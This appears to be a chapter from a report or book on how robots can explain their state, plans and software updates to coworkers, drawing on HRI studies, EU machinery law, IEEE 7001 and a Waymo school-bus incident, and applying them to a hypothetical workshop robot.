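The CoBots, four wheeled robots at Carnegie Mellon University, are an early example of combining several of these means. They drove more than 1,000 kilometres through university buildings, carrying things and escorting visitors. Veloso's *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (2017) lists questions people might ask a CoBot, such as "What are you going to do next?" and "Why are you late?" Her group used lights for people at a distance and language for people who wanted details.

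The lights had three patterns. A green bar grew as the robot progressed through a task, a fast red flash meant that something was blocking it, and a slow blue pulse meant that it needed help. In an online test, 42 people watched nine videos of a robot in ambiguous situations, such as standing still in front of a lift, and chose between four explanations of what it was doing. The robot's lights were on for half the participants and off for the other half. With the lights on, 75.66% of answers were correct, compared with 56.08% with them off.

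That is a useful gain for a strip of coloured lights, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong. Participants also chose from four written options, which is easier than working out the reason unaided. The different rhythms might help people who can't tell red from green, but the study couldn't test this because none of the participants was colour-blind.

The CoBots could also describe a trip in words, and people could ask for distances or named corridors, a short or long description, and the whole route or one part of it. In a test with 84 requests for a different description, the program identified the intended change 46 times. Veloso's group reports a success rate of 64.28%, which also counts cases where the program misread the request but the person was satisfied anyway. Users judged that the new description matched what they wanted in 40 of the 84 cases and almost matched in another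 12, so a robot can respond to a request and still not give people the answer they wanted.

Coworkers also read signals in a robot's body, whether or not anyone designed them. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014), a position paper rather than an experiment, argues that people would expect a robot with a head and eyes to look towards danger. If a robot's head turns only to aim a camera, a mechanic may take its steady gaze at the bench to mean that nothing is coming up behind him.

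### Showing the robot's goal

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick while software guesses the target and helps. The arm's movement is a mixture of two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the software's, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the software's confidence in its guess about the person's target. Suppose the person steers left towards a bottle at 10 centimetres per second, but the software guesses that the target is a cup and steers right at the same speed. If α is 0.7, the arm moves right at 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4 centimetres per second. To the person, the arm seems to be resisting. Showing a box around the cup on a screen makes the cause obvious.

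The researchers asked 25 people to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling. Each person tried the arm without assistance, with assistance but no feedback, and with four kinds of feedback. The simple tablet version drew a box around the most likely target, and the detailed one drew a box around every candidate and showed its confidence score. The simple headphone version named the most likely target whenever it changed, and the detailed one read out the likely candidates with their scores. The same software guessed the target throughout.

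Feedback aligned the robot's guesses with people's intentions and reduced the number of corrections they made. Showing all the candidates did not consistently improve either alignment or trust. Preferences depended on the task. For the shelves, 13 of the 25 people liked the detailed screen best and six the simple one. For the recycling, which involved a clutter of six objects, only four preferred the detailed screen and 12 the simple one. So people preferred a simpler screen when the table was more cluttered, although these are small numbers.

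Only three people liked speech best for the shelves, and only six for the recycling. That comparison favours the screen, because the participants sat at a task and watched it closely. A mechanic with his head under a bonnet won't see a tablet, but the detailed speech wouldn't suit him either. The paper's 21-word sample sentence about a bottle and a cup would take about eight seconds to say at an ordinary pace, and the workshop robot could drive 12 metres in that time.

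To keep it short, the detailed speech also left out any candidate with a confidence of 40% or less. If the scores add up to 100%, a robot that gives three objects equal confidence would have none above the threshold and would say nothing, when the person especially needs to know that it is unsure. A designer who uses such a threshold should add a phrase like "I'm not sure which one" for these cases.

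### Graphics placed over the room

With augmented reality, a mechanic could see the robot's path on the floor without looking away at a screen. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) compared an augmented reality headset with a phone that displayed the same information. Thirty people, 15 with each interface, walked between tables in a cluttered room while a four-legged robot searched ahead of them. The headset marked the robot with a red ball that stayed visible through obstacles, and drew arrows on the floor for the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path.

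At three points, the researchers stopped the robot, blanked the headset display and asked six questions. Some were about perception ("Where was the robot relative to you?"), some about comprehension (whether the robot was getting closer or farther away), and some about what would happen next (whether it could hit a person who stood still). They asked similar questions about the surroundings, where a toy car, a low obstacle and a passer-by had appeared.

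At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people using augmented reality knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 using phones. This evidence is fairly weak, because an exact test on those counts gives a probability of about 5% that chance alone would produce so large a gap, and the other two perception questions about the robot showed no clear difference. One of those questions was easy, and for the other, people could hear the robot beside them. People using augmented reality were no better at understanding or predicting what the robot was doing, or at noticing their surroundings. Both groups rated their workload similarly.

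Eye tracking suggests why. Phone users spent 64.7% of their fixation time (the time their eyes rested on something) on the phone. Headset users spent 35.0% on the small map in the corner of their view and another 28.3% on the graphics placed over the room. Both groups spent about the same share on the room itself, 29.8% with the headset and 29.4% with the phone. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend fewer overlays, such as a sign at each turn instead of a continuous line on the floor.

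Both groups wore the headset, which narrows the view, so phone users might have noticed more without it. A researcher also steered the robot along a fixed route, so no change of plan ever made the arrows on the floor wrong. The workshop robot will replan whenever someone leaves a trolley in the aisle, and a mechanic who trusted the old arrows could step into its new path.

### What EU law and IEEE 7001 ask for

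The European Union's machinery regulation requires makers, where relevant, to adapt machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy so that they respond to people adequately and communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly (Annex III, section 1.1.6). These communications could include, for example, "what it is going to do and why", so a flashing light that only means "moving" may not be enough.

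The duty has gaps. If a frozen network doesn't count as self-evolving, the maker of a robot that uses one doesn't have to give operators this explanation. The machine must respond to "people" but has to communicate its plans only to "operators", so a visitor walking past may not be told about them. The section doesn't specify how early operators must get the information or how to test whether they understand it.

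Other parts of the same annex add some detail. Makers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so they can't build a robot that is safe only if a mechanic constantly watches its screen. They must also adapt the interface to the operators' foreseeable characteristics, which in a workshop would include colour blindness and wearing ear defenders. Any machine that could start while someone is in the danger zone must give a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent the start.

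IEEE 7001 covers more people. The international engineering association IEEE published this voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems in 2021. It has separate scales for users, the public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | What the user gets | Example in the workshop |
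|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system behaves in typical situations | A manual |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulated aisle to practise in |
| 3 | A brief explanation of what the system has just done, on request | "Why did you stop?" |
| 4 | A brief explanation of what it would do in a given situation, on request | "What would you do if I left a trolley here?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | A display that changes with the task and the person reading it |

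A maker can use these levels to state a goal that somebody else can check, which is difficult with a word like "comprehensible". The CoBots' spoken accounts would come close to level 3, and the method by Hayes and Shah, which finds a short description of when a robot waits, could help with level 4. But the scale measures only what the maker provides, not whether it helps. Level 5 doesn't mean showing everything, and the study by Belsare and colleagues gives a good reason not to. If a mechanic has two seconds to move, a clear light may help more than any of these explanations.

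### The remote assistant in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

According to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another ordinary car drove past the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, more than a thousand miles away, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

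The car stopped and sent the assistant a relevant question, much as a cautious designer would want. But asking a person about something the robot is unsure of helps only if the person can see enough to answer. The NTSB hasn't said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong, so the problem could be the pictures, the question, the assistant or some combination of them.

The wording alone could cause errors because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An assistant who sees a school bus but can't make out its lights might answer "No" to mean "not as far as I can tell", and the car would treat that as a definite "No".

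The view matters even for a careful assistant. Suppose the software had put the chance that the bus was loading at 90%. Suppose also that an assistant with a good view wrongly answers "No" for 2% of loading buses and correctly answers "No" for 98% of other buses. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

With a poor view, the assistant might miss 20% of loading buses. The chance that the bus is still loading children is then about 65%, even though the assistant has said it isn't. The designers could let the car drive on only if its own estimate and the assistant's answer together make the risk small enough.

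A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children rather than just delay an empty car. A better prompt would show live video of the bus's lights and stop arms, with a separate question about each and a warning that the car will drive past if the answer is "No". It would also include an "I can't tell" option that keeps the car where it is. After any answer, the car should keep checking the stop arms and override a "No" if it detects that they are out.

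EU machinery law has a similar rule, although it doesn't cover Waymo's cars. A remote supervisor may start, stop or move an autonomous mobile machine only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The information from the machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation.

Remote assistants can be useful when they have time and a suitable task. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, leaving the student with minor injuries, remote assistance called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The CoBots relied on strangers to press lift buttons, and people sometimes told them the wrong floor. When a CoBot recognised that it was in the wrong place, it replanned. Because a wrong answer only delayed the robot by a few minutes, it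 could ask anyone nearby.

The workshop robot needs to make the same distinction. It can ask any mechanic which of two bearings she wants. To find out whether the lane behind a shelf is clear, it should ask someone who can see that lane, and still approach slowly enough to stop.

### One screen for the workshop robot

Suppose the maker fits a screen 15 centimetres high on the robot and wants mechanics to read it from three metres away. The letters need to be about 2 centimetres high. With gaps between the lines, the screen has room for five lines, which is a useful limit.

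| Line on the screen | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Next: north aisle to bin 14, in 5 seconds | People can get out of the way or stop the robot before it moves |
| Why: Ana asked for a bearing | Ana can correct a misunderstanding before the robot leaves |
| People detected: 2. Slowing | Anyone can compare the number with the people in the aisle |
| Unsure: which bearing? Please choose | Somebody can help without having to guess why the robot has stopped |
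| Version 13: metal parts up to 5 kg. No glass | A mechanic can check whether a job is allowed before giving it |

The first line names the aisle as well as the bin, because a person who has to stand clear cares more about the route than the destination. A count of people is less informative than a map with a dot for each person, but it is quicker to read. If three people are in the aisle and the screen shows two, the robot has missed somebody. The count doesn't show who was missed, so all three should keep out of the robot's way. The count must come from the same list that the speed controller uses, or the screen could show the right number while the controller uses a different one.

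The fourth line stays blank unless the robot is uncertain about something a person can resolve. When it is, a mechanic can touch the line to choose between pictures of both bearings, "neither", and "I can't tell". The last line uses the limits in the approval documents rather than the robot's own estimate of what it can do, because the robot may be physically able to lift a glass tube that nobody has approved it to carry.

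A small moving mark in the corner shows that the screen is live. If the data are more than half a second old, the screen should show only "display not working", because a frozen screen that still shows "slowing" is more dangerous than one that shows no status. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 75 centimetres in half a second.

Lights around the base can show the robot's state to people who aren't looking at the screen. The slow blue pulse that the CoBots used for "needs help" would also work here. For an ordinary blockage, amber would be better than their fast red flash, because red on industrial machines normally means an emergency. The emergency stop should be a physical button that works even if the screen fails.

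The program that produces these messages shouldn't have to wait for the robot's ordinary jobs. Dixon reports a check on Care-O-bot, a household robot with 31 ranked behaviours, only one of which could run at a time. One behaviour was to go to the living room and say that the fridge door was open. Model checking showed that the robot would not always do this when the door was open and nobody had been told, although it always did once the behaviour had been scheduled. A missed fridge message wastes some electricity, but somebody could get hurt if the robot failed to say that it was reversing.

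The screen leaves out the camera picture, the full object list and all confidence scores. A mechanic can open them through a menu when the robot is standing still.

### Clutter, overtrust and tidy stories

A display tends to become cluttered because each extra item looks harmless by itself. An engineer might add the battery level after one robot runs flat, then a wheel temperature, then a second map. Even displays designed to avoid clutter can take some learning. In *ReachVox* (2025), a study of a virtual-reality display that shows where a robot arm can reach, six participants found that it made the task easier and faster, but two found it confusing at first.

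For each item shown to coworkers, the maker should be able to name a decision it would change. The same test works for the robot's questions. If the robot asks 60 questions a day and people confirm its first choice in 57 of them, they will soon confirm without looking. The maker could let the robot make harmless choices without asking, such as which of two identical bins to use first, and have it ask only about the others.

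Overtrust is harder to deal with because a good display can cause it. In the study of the CoBots' lights, people who had seen the lights disagreed more strongly than those who hadn't that the videos had lowered their trust in robots (4.29 versus 3.52 on a five-point scale), although nothing in the videos showed that the robot with lights was safer. In the study by Qu and colleagues, headset users were slightly more confident of noticing unexpected changes than phone users (3.0 versus 2.47 out of 5), but their answers about the surroundings were no better. The difference in confidence could be chance, but its direction should worry designers.

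A more reliable display makes this worse, because people stop checking it. Suppose the robot passes a mechanic 20 times a day and its screen fails to count him once in 1,000 passes. The count would be wrong about once in 50 working days, and after ten weeks of correct counts he would probably have stopped checking. The display should therefore never say "safe" or show a green light that invites people to step in front of the robot. The maker should also test the display with deliberate errors, on a robot that can't hurt anyone. If people walk into the robot's path because the screen shows "slowing", the display has made them less careful, even if they like it.

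A tidy story is an explanation that sounds complete but doesn't match the robot's actual state. If glare on the camera makes the robot stop but the screen shows "waiting for a person to pass", the mechanic looks around, sees nobody, and decides the robot is just being cautious. He would have wiped the lens if the screen had shown "stopped: camera image unclear".

Programs that write fluent explanations make this more likely, since they can produce a plausible reason for anything. The speech in the study by Belsare and colleagues used fixed sentences, and the program filled in the object and score that the control software was using. Fixed sentences are less pleasant to listen to, but they make made-up reasons less likely. The workshop robot's "why" line should work the same way, with "reason unknown" as one of the permitted sentences. Engineers can check the reasons the robot gives by replaying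 recorded stops, as in the 10:42 investigation.

Short summaries can mislead even when every word is true. For example, "Delivered the bearing to bench 3" leaves out that the robot dropped it twice on the way. Mechanics don't need the main screen to report every dropped washer, but whoever is about to fit that bearing in a wheel hub needs to know it was dropped.

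## Telling people what an update changed and checking that they understood

The screen shows what the robot is doing now, but mechanics also act on what they remember. After a year of working beside version 12, a mechanic knows that the robot fumbles thin washers and handles bearings well, so he watches it when it handles washers and turns his back when it carries bearings. His understanding of what the robot knows, can do and will do next is called a *mental model*. An update can change the robot overnight and leave his mental model out of date.

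### How a better robot can make a worse team

In the paired test described earlier, version 12 failed 60 cases in 1,000. Version 13 failed 40, including 10 that version 12 had handled correctly. Suppose the mechanics had learned exactly which 60 kinds of job to watch, so that they were watching whenever version 12 failed. If they keep watching only those jobs after the update, they will not be watching for 10 of version 13's 40 failures, even though it fails a third less often.

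Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem in AI systems that give advice. Their example is a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. Although the new version is more accurate overall, she may now make worse decisions about some elderly patients.

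Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* with a person's mental model if the new version is right wherever the person trusts the system and the old version was right. A developer with thousands of users can't know what each of them trusts. The stricter, global definition therefore leaves the person out, and requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this, so a score measures how close they come:

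C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

For versions 12 and 13 of the workshop robot, C = 930/940 ≈ 0.99. This score is high, but it gives dropping a washer the same weight as failing to detect a mechanic.

To test the effect on people, the researchers paid online workers to play a game with an AI assistant called Marvin, which judged whether objects were defective. Workers who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

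Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. One group got a compatible update, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. Another group got an incompatible update, and Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one made them worse than no update, because workers had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

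A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round. The better Marvin can raise that to at most 3.4 cents. But if all of its errors now involve objects on which she trusts it, she earns only 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents a round until she notices. The researchers set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work, and a smaller one would reduce the loss.

The full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, also found that people learn an AI's failures more easily when the pattern involves few features and no randomness. A robot's failures are hard to learn by this standard, because it may drop an oily casting on Tuesday and hold an identical one on Wednesday.

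Ordinary retraining does not by itself produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved in all six comparisons, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a mature robot, because few updates multiply the training data by 25. A score of 0.40 on a yes-or-no question also implies that at least one of the two versions was right at most about 63% of the time.

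Developers can encourage compatibility during training. Normally, training minimises a loss L, which measures how wrong the network is on each example. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, λL, for every example that the old version got right. With λ = 1, those examples count double. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but high compatibility meant giving up more accuracy.

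*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this penalty to individual users. In one of its experiments, one version of the adapted penalty improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility for four users and worsened it for two. The idea suits a personal assistant better than a robot that twelve mechanics share. The maker would also have to verify twelve versions if each mechanic had their own.

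### Unannounced updates and bare notices

People may not notice an update even when it greatly changes the output. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War portraits using face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the program randomly used either an old or a new model for each one. The old model returned 378 candidates on average, and the new one returned 20.

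After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed. They were right 48.87% of the time, which is about chance. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it had not. Most searches used a new portrait, so participants could easily attribute a difference to the picture. A mechanic has a better chance of noticing a change, at least in jobs that come up often.

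Mohanty and colleagues also report that the better model hardly improved people's results. Participants found 63% of the correct matches with the new model and 56% with the old one, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. But these figures count only matches that the model had retrieved, so they leave out much of the new model's advantage. In a separate benchmark, the new model retrieved 76% of the correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the rates suggests that people found roughly 48% of all correct matches with the new model and 30% with the old one. So although the experiment is good evidence that people miss updates, it is poor evidence that they fail to benefit from them.

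In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site learned that a "new model" was available but got no details. They could switch between the models for two weeks. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. They also invented explanations of how the models differed. One thought that the new model could read writing in the pictures, and another that the old one was slower, although both took the same time.

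So a notice that says only "software updated" leaves people to guess what changed. A useful notice names specific situations, such as "Version 14 slows down for anyone pushing a trolley. It still can't carry more than 5 kilograms." The second sentence is meant to stop people assuming that everything has improved. Neither of these studies tested notices this specific, so it isn't clear how much such notices would help.

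### Showing the versions side by side

The maker can also show people how both versions act in the same situation. To produce *disagreement summaries*, a program searches for situations in which two policies act differently, then shows people the most informative ones.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) builds on earlier work by Amitai and Amir to test whether such examples help people recognise a bad update. The 280 participants watched a simulated agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves, and the program chose a new policy that best matched their corrections. The new policy was sometimes worse overall, and participants knew this could happen.

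One group then saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a randomly chosen board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. These groups could accept or reject the new policy. A fourth group got only a written notice, and the program installed every update for them.

When the update was harmful overall, people who had seen the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who had seen the board they had corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, so they accepted harmful updates more often than they rejected them. The same mistake is likely in a workshop. If a mechanic complains that the robot drops bearings, the maker will naturally show him the new version picking up bearings. The mechanic sees that the problem he reported is fixed, but not whether the update changed how the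 robot handles castings.

Familiar examples had one advantage. When an update had improved the agent on the corrected board, people who saw that board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the largest difference. People who saw the corrected board also agreed more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction barely differed between the groups. So a maker that chose its demonstrations by asking people which they liked could easily choose the wrong ones.

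The experiment provides little evidence about written notices, because the group that got them had no choice to make. A single striking example can also mislead. If an update scores one point higher on each of 17 boards and ten points lower on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but an example chosen for the largest difference shows only the loss. The workshop robot's maker already has the cases from its paired test in which the two versions behaved differently, and it can show several of them, including the worst regressions and the improvements people are most likely to encounter.

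### Explaining only the difference that matters

Sometimes a single wrong belief is the only reason a robot's behavior surprises someone. In 2017, Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed treating explanation as *model reconciliation*. In their approach, a program compares the robot's model of a task with an estimate of the person's model. It then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one in that model too.

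Suppose a mechanic expects the robot to take the north aisle, which is 30 metres long, rather than the south aisle, which is 45 metres long. He believes it drives at 1.5 metres per second in both, so the trips should take 20 and 30 seconds. An update has reduced the north aisle's speed limit to 0.5 metres per second, so that trip now takes 60 seconds. The same update changed the charging schedule and forty bin numbers, but the robot only needs to tell him about the new speed limit. He can then work out why it goes south.

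This method computes explanations, but the 2017 paper did not test whether they help people predict what a robot will do. The method also needs a planner whose model consists of explicit facts and costs. If a retrained network grips a part differently, there may be no single fact to correct. Finally, the method needs an estimate of what the mechanic believes. The version he last worked with is a reasonable first guess, but asking him what he expects the robot to do would be better.

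### Practice, and feeling informed

Supervised practice can show people that their expectations are wrong. Some evidence for this comes from a robot's first introduction, though not from an update. In *Dynamics of Mental Models*, Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit for five weeks. A wheeled robot patrolled the patients' rooms and alerted staff on their phones if it found someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open.

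Staff answered multiple-choice questions such as "What will the robot do after a 'closed door' alarm?" and rated how sure they were of each answer. The researchers converted both to a scale from 0 to 1, calling the score for correct answers *objective understanding* and the rating *subjective understanding*. Each question had five options, so random guessing would score about 0.2.

Nineteen people answered the questions just before and just after a hands-on tutorial.

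| | Correct answers, before and after | Felt understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Topics the tutorial covered | 0.13 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.53 |
| Topics it did not cover | 0.24 to 0.30 (no significant change) | 0.16 to 0.41 |

The tutorial taught people something about the topics it covered, but it also made them feel that they understood the other topics. The gain in correct answers was modest and came from two questions, both about what happens after someone presses the "I handle it" button.

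The gap persisted as people used the robot. Those who had spent more hours logged in to its app felt surer about every kind of question. But they gave hardly any more correct answers on topics they could have learned about (a correlation of 0.10, which could be chance), and fewer on topics they had had no opportunity to learn about (−0.40). Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot sometimes works in ways people don't expect, and that nothing corrected their first guesses. The correlations use 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, so they are less certain than if 67 people had each filled in one.

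A robot maker learns little by asking mechanics whether they understood an update. Practice should include situations where the update changed the robot's behavior, and mechanics should say what they expect the robot to do before it moves. Otherwise they can watch it do something new and feel that they had expected it.

### When people teach the robot themselves

A robot that learns while in use may change without a software release to announce the change. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) studied how people experience teaching such a robot. Sixty students each had five sessions, usually about six days apart, with a Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. In each session, they taught it five household objects by placing them on a table and typing the objects' names. They then asked it to point to objects from that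 session or earlier sessions.

The students didn't know which of three learning methods their robot used. Twenty students worked with each method. The first trained only on the new objects, so the robot tended to forget the old ones. The second stored a separate summary of each object's appearance without changing earlier summaries. The third kept all the old pictures and retrained on everything each time.

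| Measure | Trained on new objects only | Separate summaries | Retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found, first and last session | About 50% and 25% | About 50% in both | About 60% and 45% |
| Trust over the sessions, out of 5 | Fell from 2.52 to 1.51 | Significantly lower than at first in one later session | No significant change |
| Competence in the last session, out of 7 | 3.27 | 4.49 | 4.63 |

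Usability ratings also fell with the forgetful robot, from 73.3 to 59.0 out of 100, but people did not find it more work to teach. Ratings of effort stayed low with all three methods.

This drop in trust was reasonable, since the robot had become less reliable. But the scale measured trust in the robot as a whole, so it can't show whether people knew which objects the robot had forgotten. A mechanic who trusts the robot a little less with everything may still look away when it is about to make a mistake. The third robot also found about 15 percentage points fewer objects in later sessions, but trust in it did not fall significantly, so people may overlook a moderate decline.

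Students chose which objects to test, and in the later sessions many who had the forgetful robot tested mostly new ones, so they missed some of what it had forgotten. A workshop could easily miss forgetting in the same way if it tested only the part it had just taught. Ayub and colleagues suggest that the robot should show how many times it has been taught each object and how many examples it needs. It would help more to retest a few old objects after each lesson and show the mechanic any that the robot no longer finds.

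### Ten predictions

The best way to find out whether people have understood an update is to ask them what the robot will do. Suppose version 14 of the workshop robot corrects the fault behind the 10:42 incident and makes four other changes. Before the update arrives, each mechanic gets ten short descriptions or video clips that stop just before the robot acts, and predicts what the updated robot will do next. The update changes the robot's behavior in five of these situations, and each of the five is paired with a similar one in which its behavior stays the same.

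| Changed situation | Version 13 | Version 14 | Similar, unchanged situation | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanic pushes a trolley along the lane | Passes at full speed | Slows down | A mechanic walks along the lane | Slow down |
| An empty trolley blocks one of two aisles | Waits | Takes the other aisle | A closed door blocks the only route | Wait |
| Someone asks for a glass sight tube | Refuses | Fetches it | Someone asks for a 7-kilogram casting | Refuse |
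| Two bins hold identical washers | Asks which bin to use | Uses the nearer bin | Two different bearings fit the request | Ask |
| The battery runs low during a delivery | Finishes the delivery | Takes the part to the dock | The battery runs low with the gripper empty | Go to the dock |

The maker should get the correct answers by running version 14 in these situations, because the release notes may be wrong. The situations should differ from the ones in the briefing, or the test will measure only how well people remember the briefing.

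The maker should score the five changed situations separately from the five unchanged ones, because a total out of ten would hide which kind of mistake a mechanic is making. A mechanic who knows version 13 perfectly but has heard nothing about version 14 would score five. So would a mechanic who has learned every change but wrongly expects new behaviour in all five unchanged situations too, such as the robot carrying the heavy casting or choosing between the different bearings without asking.

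| Changed cases right | Unchanged cases right | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | He can predict the new version | Let him work as usual and ask again in two weeks |
| 0 to 3 | 4 or 5 | He still expects version 13 | Show both versions side by side in the cases he missed |
| 4 or 5 | 0 to 3 | He thinks the changes go further than they do | Show him each changed case beside its unchanged partner |
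| 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | He has no reliable picture of either version | Start again with supervised practice |

The second row needs a check. If his wrong answers match what version 13 did, he has missed the update. If they match neither version, he is probably guessing.

Each question should offer at least three answers. Someone who guesses has a 4.5% chance of getting at least four out of five questions right when each has three answers, and a 19% chance when each has two. With only five questions, a mechanic who predicts the robot correctly 80% of the time will still score three or less about a quarter of the time, so the maker should treat a three as a reason to ask more questions, not as a failure.

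Some errors matter regardless of the score. If a mechanic expects the robot to slow down in a situation where it drives on, he needs a briefing before he next works in the lane. The opposite error will usually waste only a little of his time. It also helps to ask how sure he is of each answer, because he is least likely to discover a mistake on his own when he is confident.

The maker should look at the answers to each question across the whole workshop. If nine of twelve mechanics get the same situation wrong, the briefing was probably unclear, or the new behaviour makes no sense to people who work there. It may then be easier to change the robot than to retrain the mechanics. No one has yet tried this test, so the maker should also compare the scores with near misses in the weeks after the release.

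### How often people can absorb a change

In the Marvin experiment, teams' results stabilized again within the 75 rounds after the update. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a similar delay in a game where people bet on an AI's answers. After the AI gave some wrong answers with high confidence, people became worse at judging when it was right, and they began to improve again only about 25 examples later.

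If a mechanic gives the robot 20 jobs a day and a change affects one job in ten, he sees the new behaviour twice a day and needs two and a half weeks to see those 25 examples. With weekly releases, he would still be getting used to the first update when the third arrived. The figure of 25 comes from a betting game and may be quite wrong for robots, but the arithmetic shows why the number of jobs between updates matters more than the number of days. Nobody will learn a change from experience if it affects a situation that arises once a month, so the maker has to demonstrate it.

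This is a good reason to save up minor changes and release them together, perhaps four times a year. Mechanics then have one briefing and one test each quarter, followed by a long period in which the robot stays the same. This also saves the workshop time, since a 15-minute briefing takes each mechanic one hour a year with quarterly releases and 13 hours with weekly ones.

But a bundle of thirty changes is hard to take in, and a test with five changed cases covers only a few of them. If one change is harmful, the maker may have to withdraw the other twenty-nine with it. None of these experiments compared one large update with several small ones, so the case for quarterly releases rests on judgement. A bundle is too big if the briefing can't cover every change that would surprise someone.

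Safety fixes shouldn't wait to be bundled with other updates. Suppose a defect causes a near miss once in 10,000 jobs, and 400 robots each do 50 jobs a day. That makes two near misses a day, or about 60 more if the fix waits for a scheduled release 30 working days away. Waymo was right to send out its school-bus correction before the next scheduled release, even though the correction did not end the problem.

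A fast fix can still surprise people. A robot that now brakes earlier is safer for the mechanic in front of it, but someone following close behind with a trolley may run into it. The maker should therefore send the fix without any convenience features that are also ready, and include a short note and a demonstration of the change. If even that would take too long, the maker can temporarily keep the robot out of the affected aisle.

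Changes that let the robot drive faster, pass closer to people or act without asking should wait until the people beside it have passed the test. The delay does little harm, because the old version is only slower or more cautious in these situations. A robot that learns in operation can follow the same timetable if it stores what it learns and starts using it only on Monday mornings, after the mechanics have seen a list of the changes.
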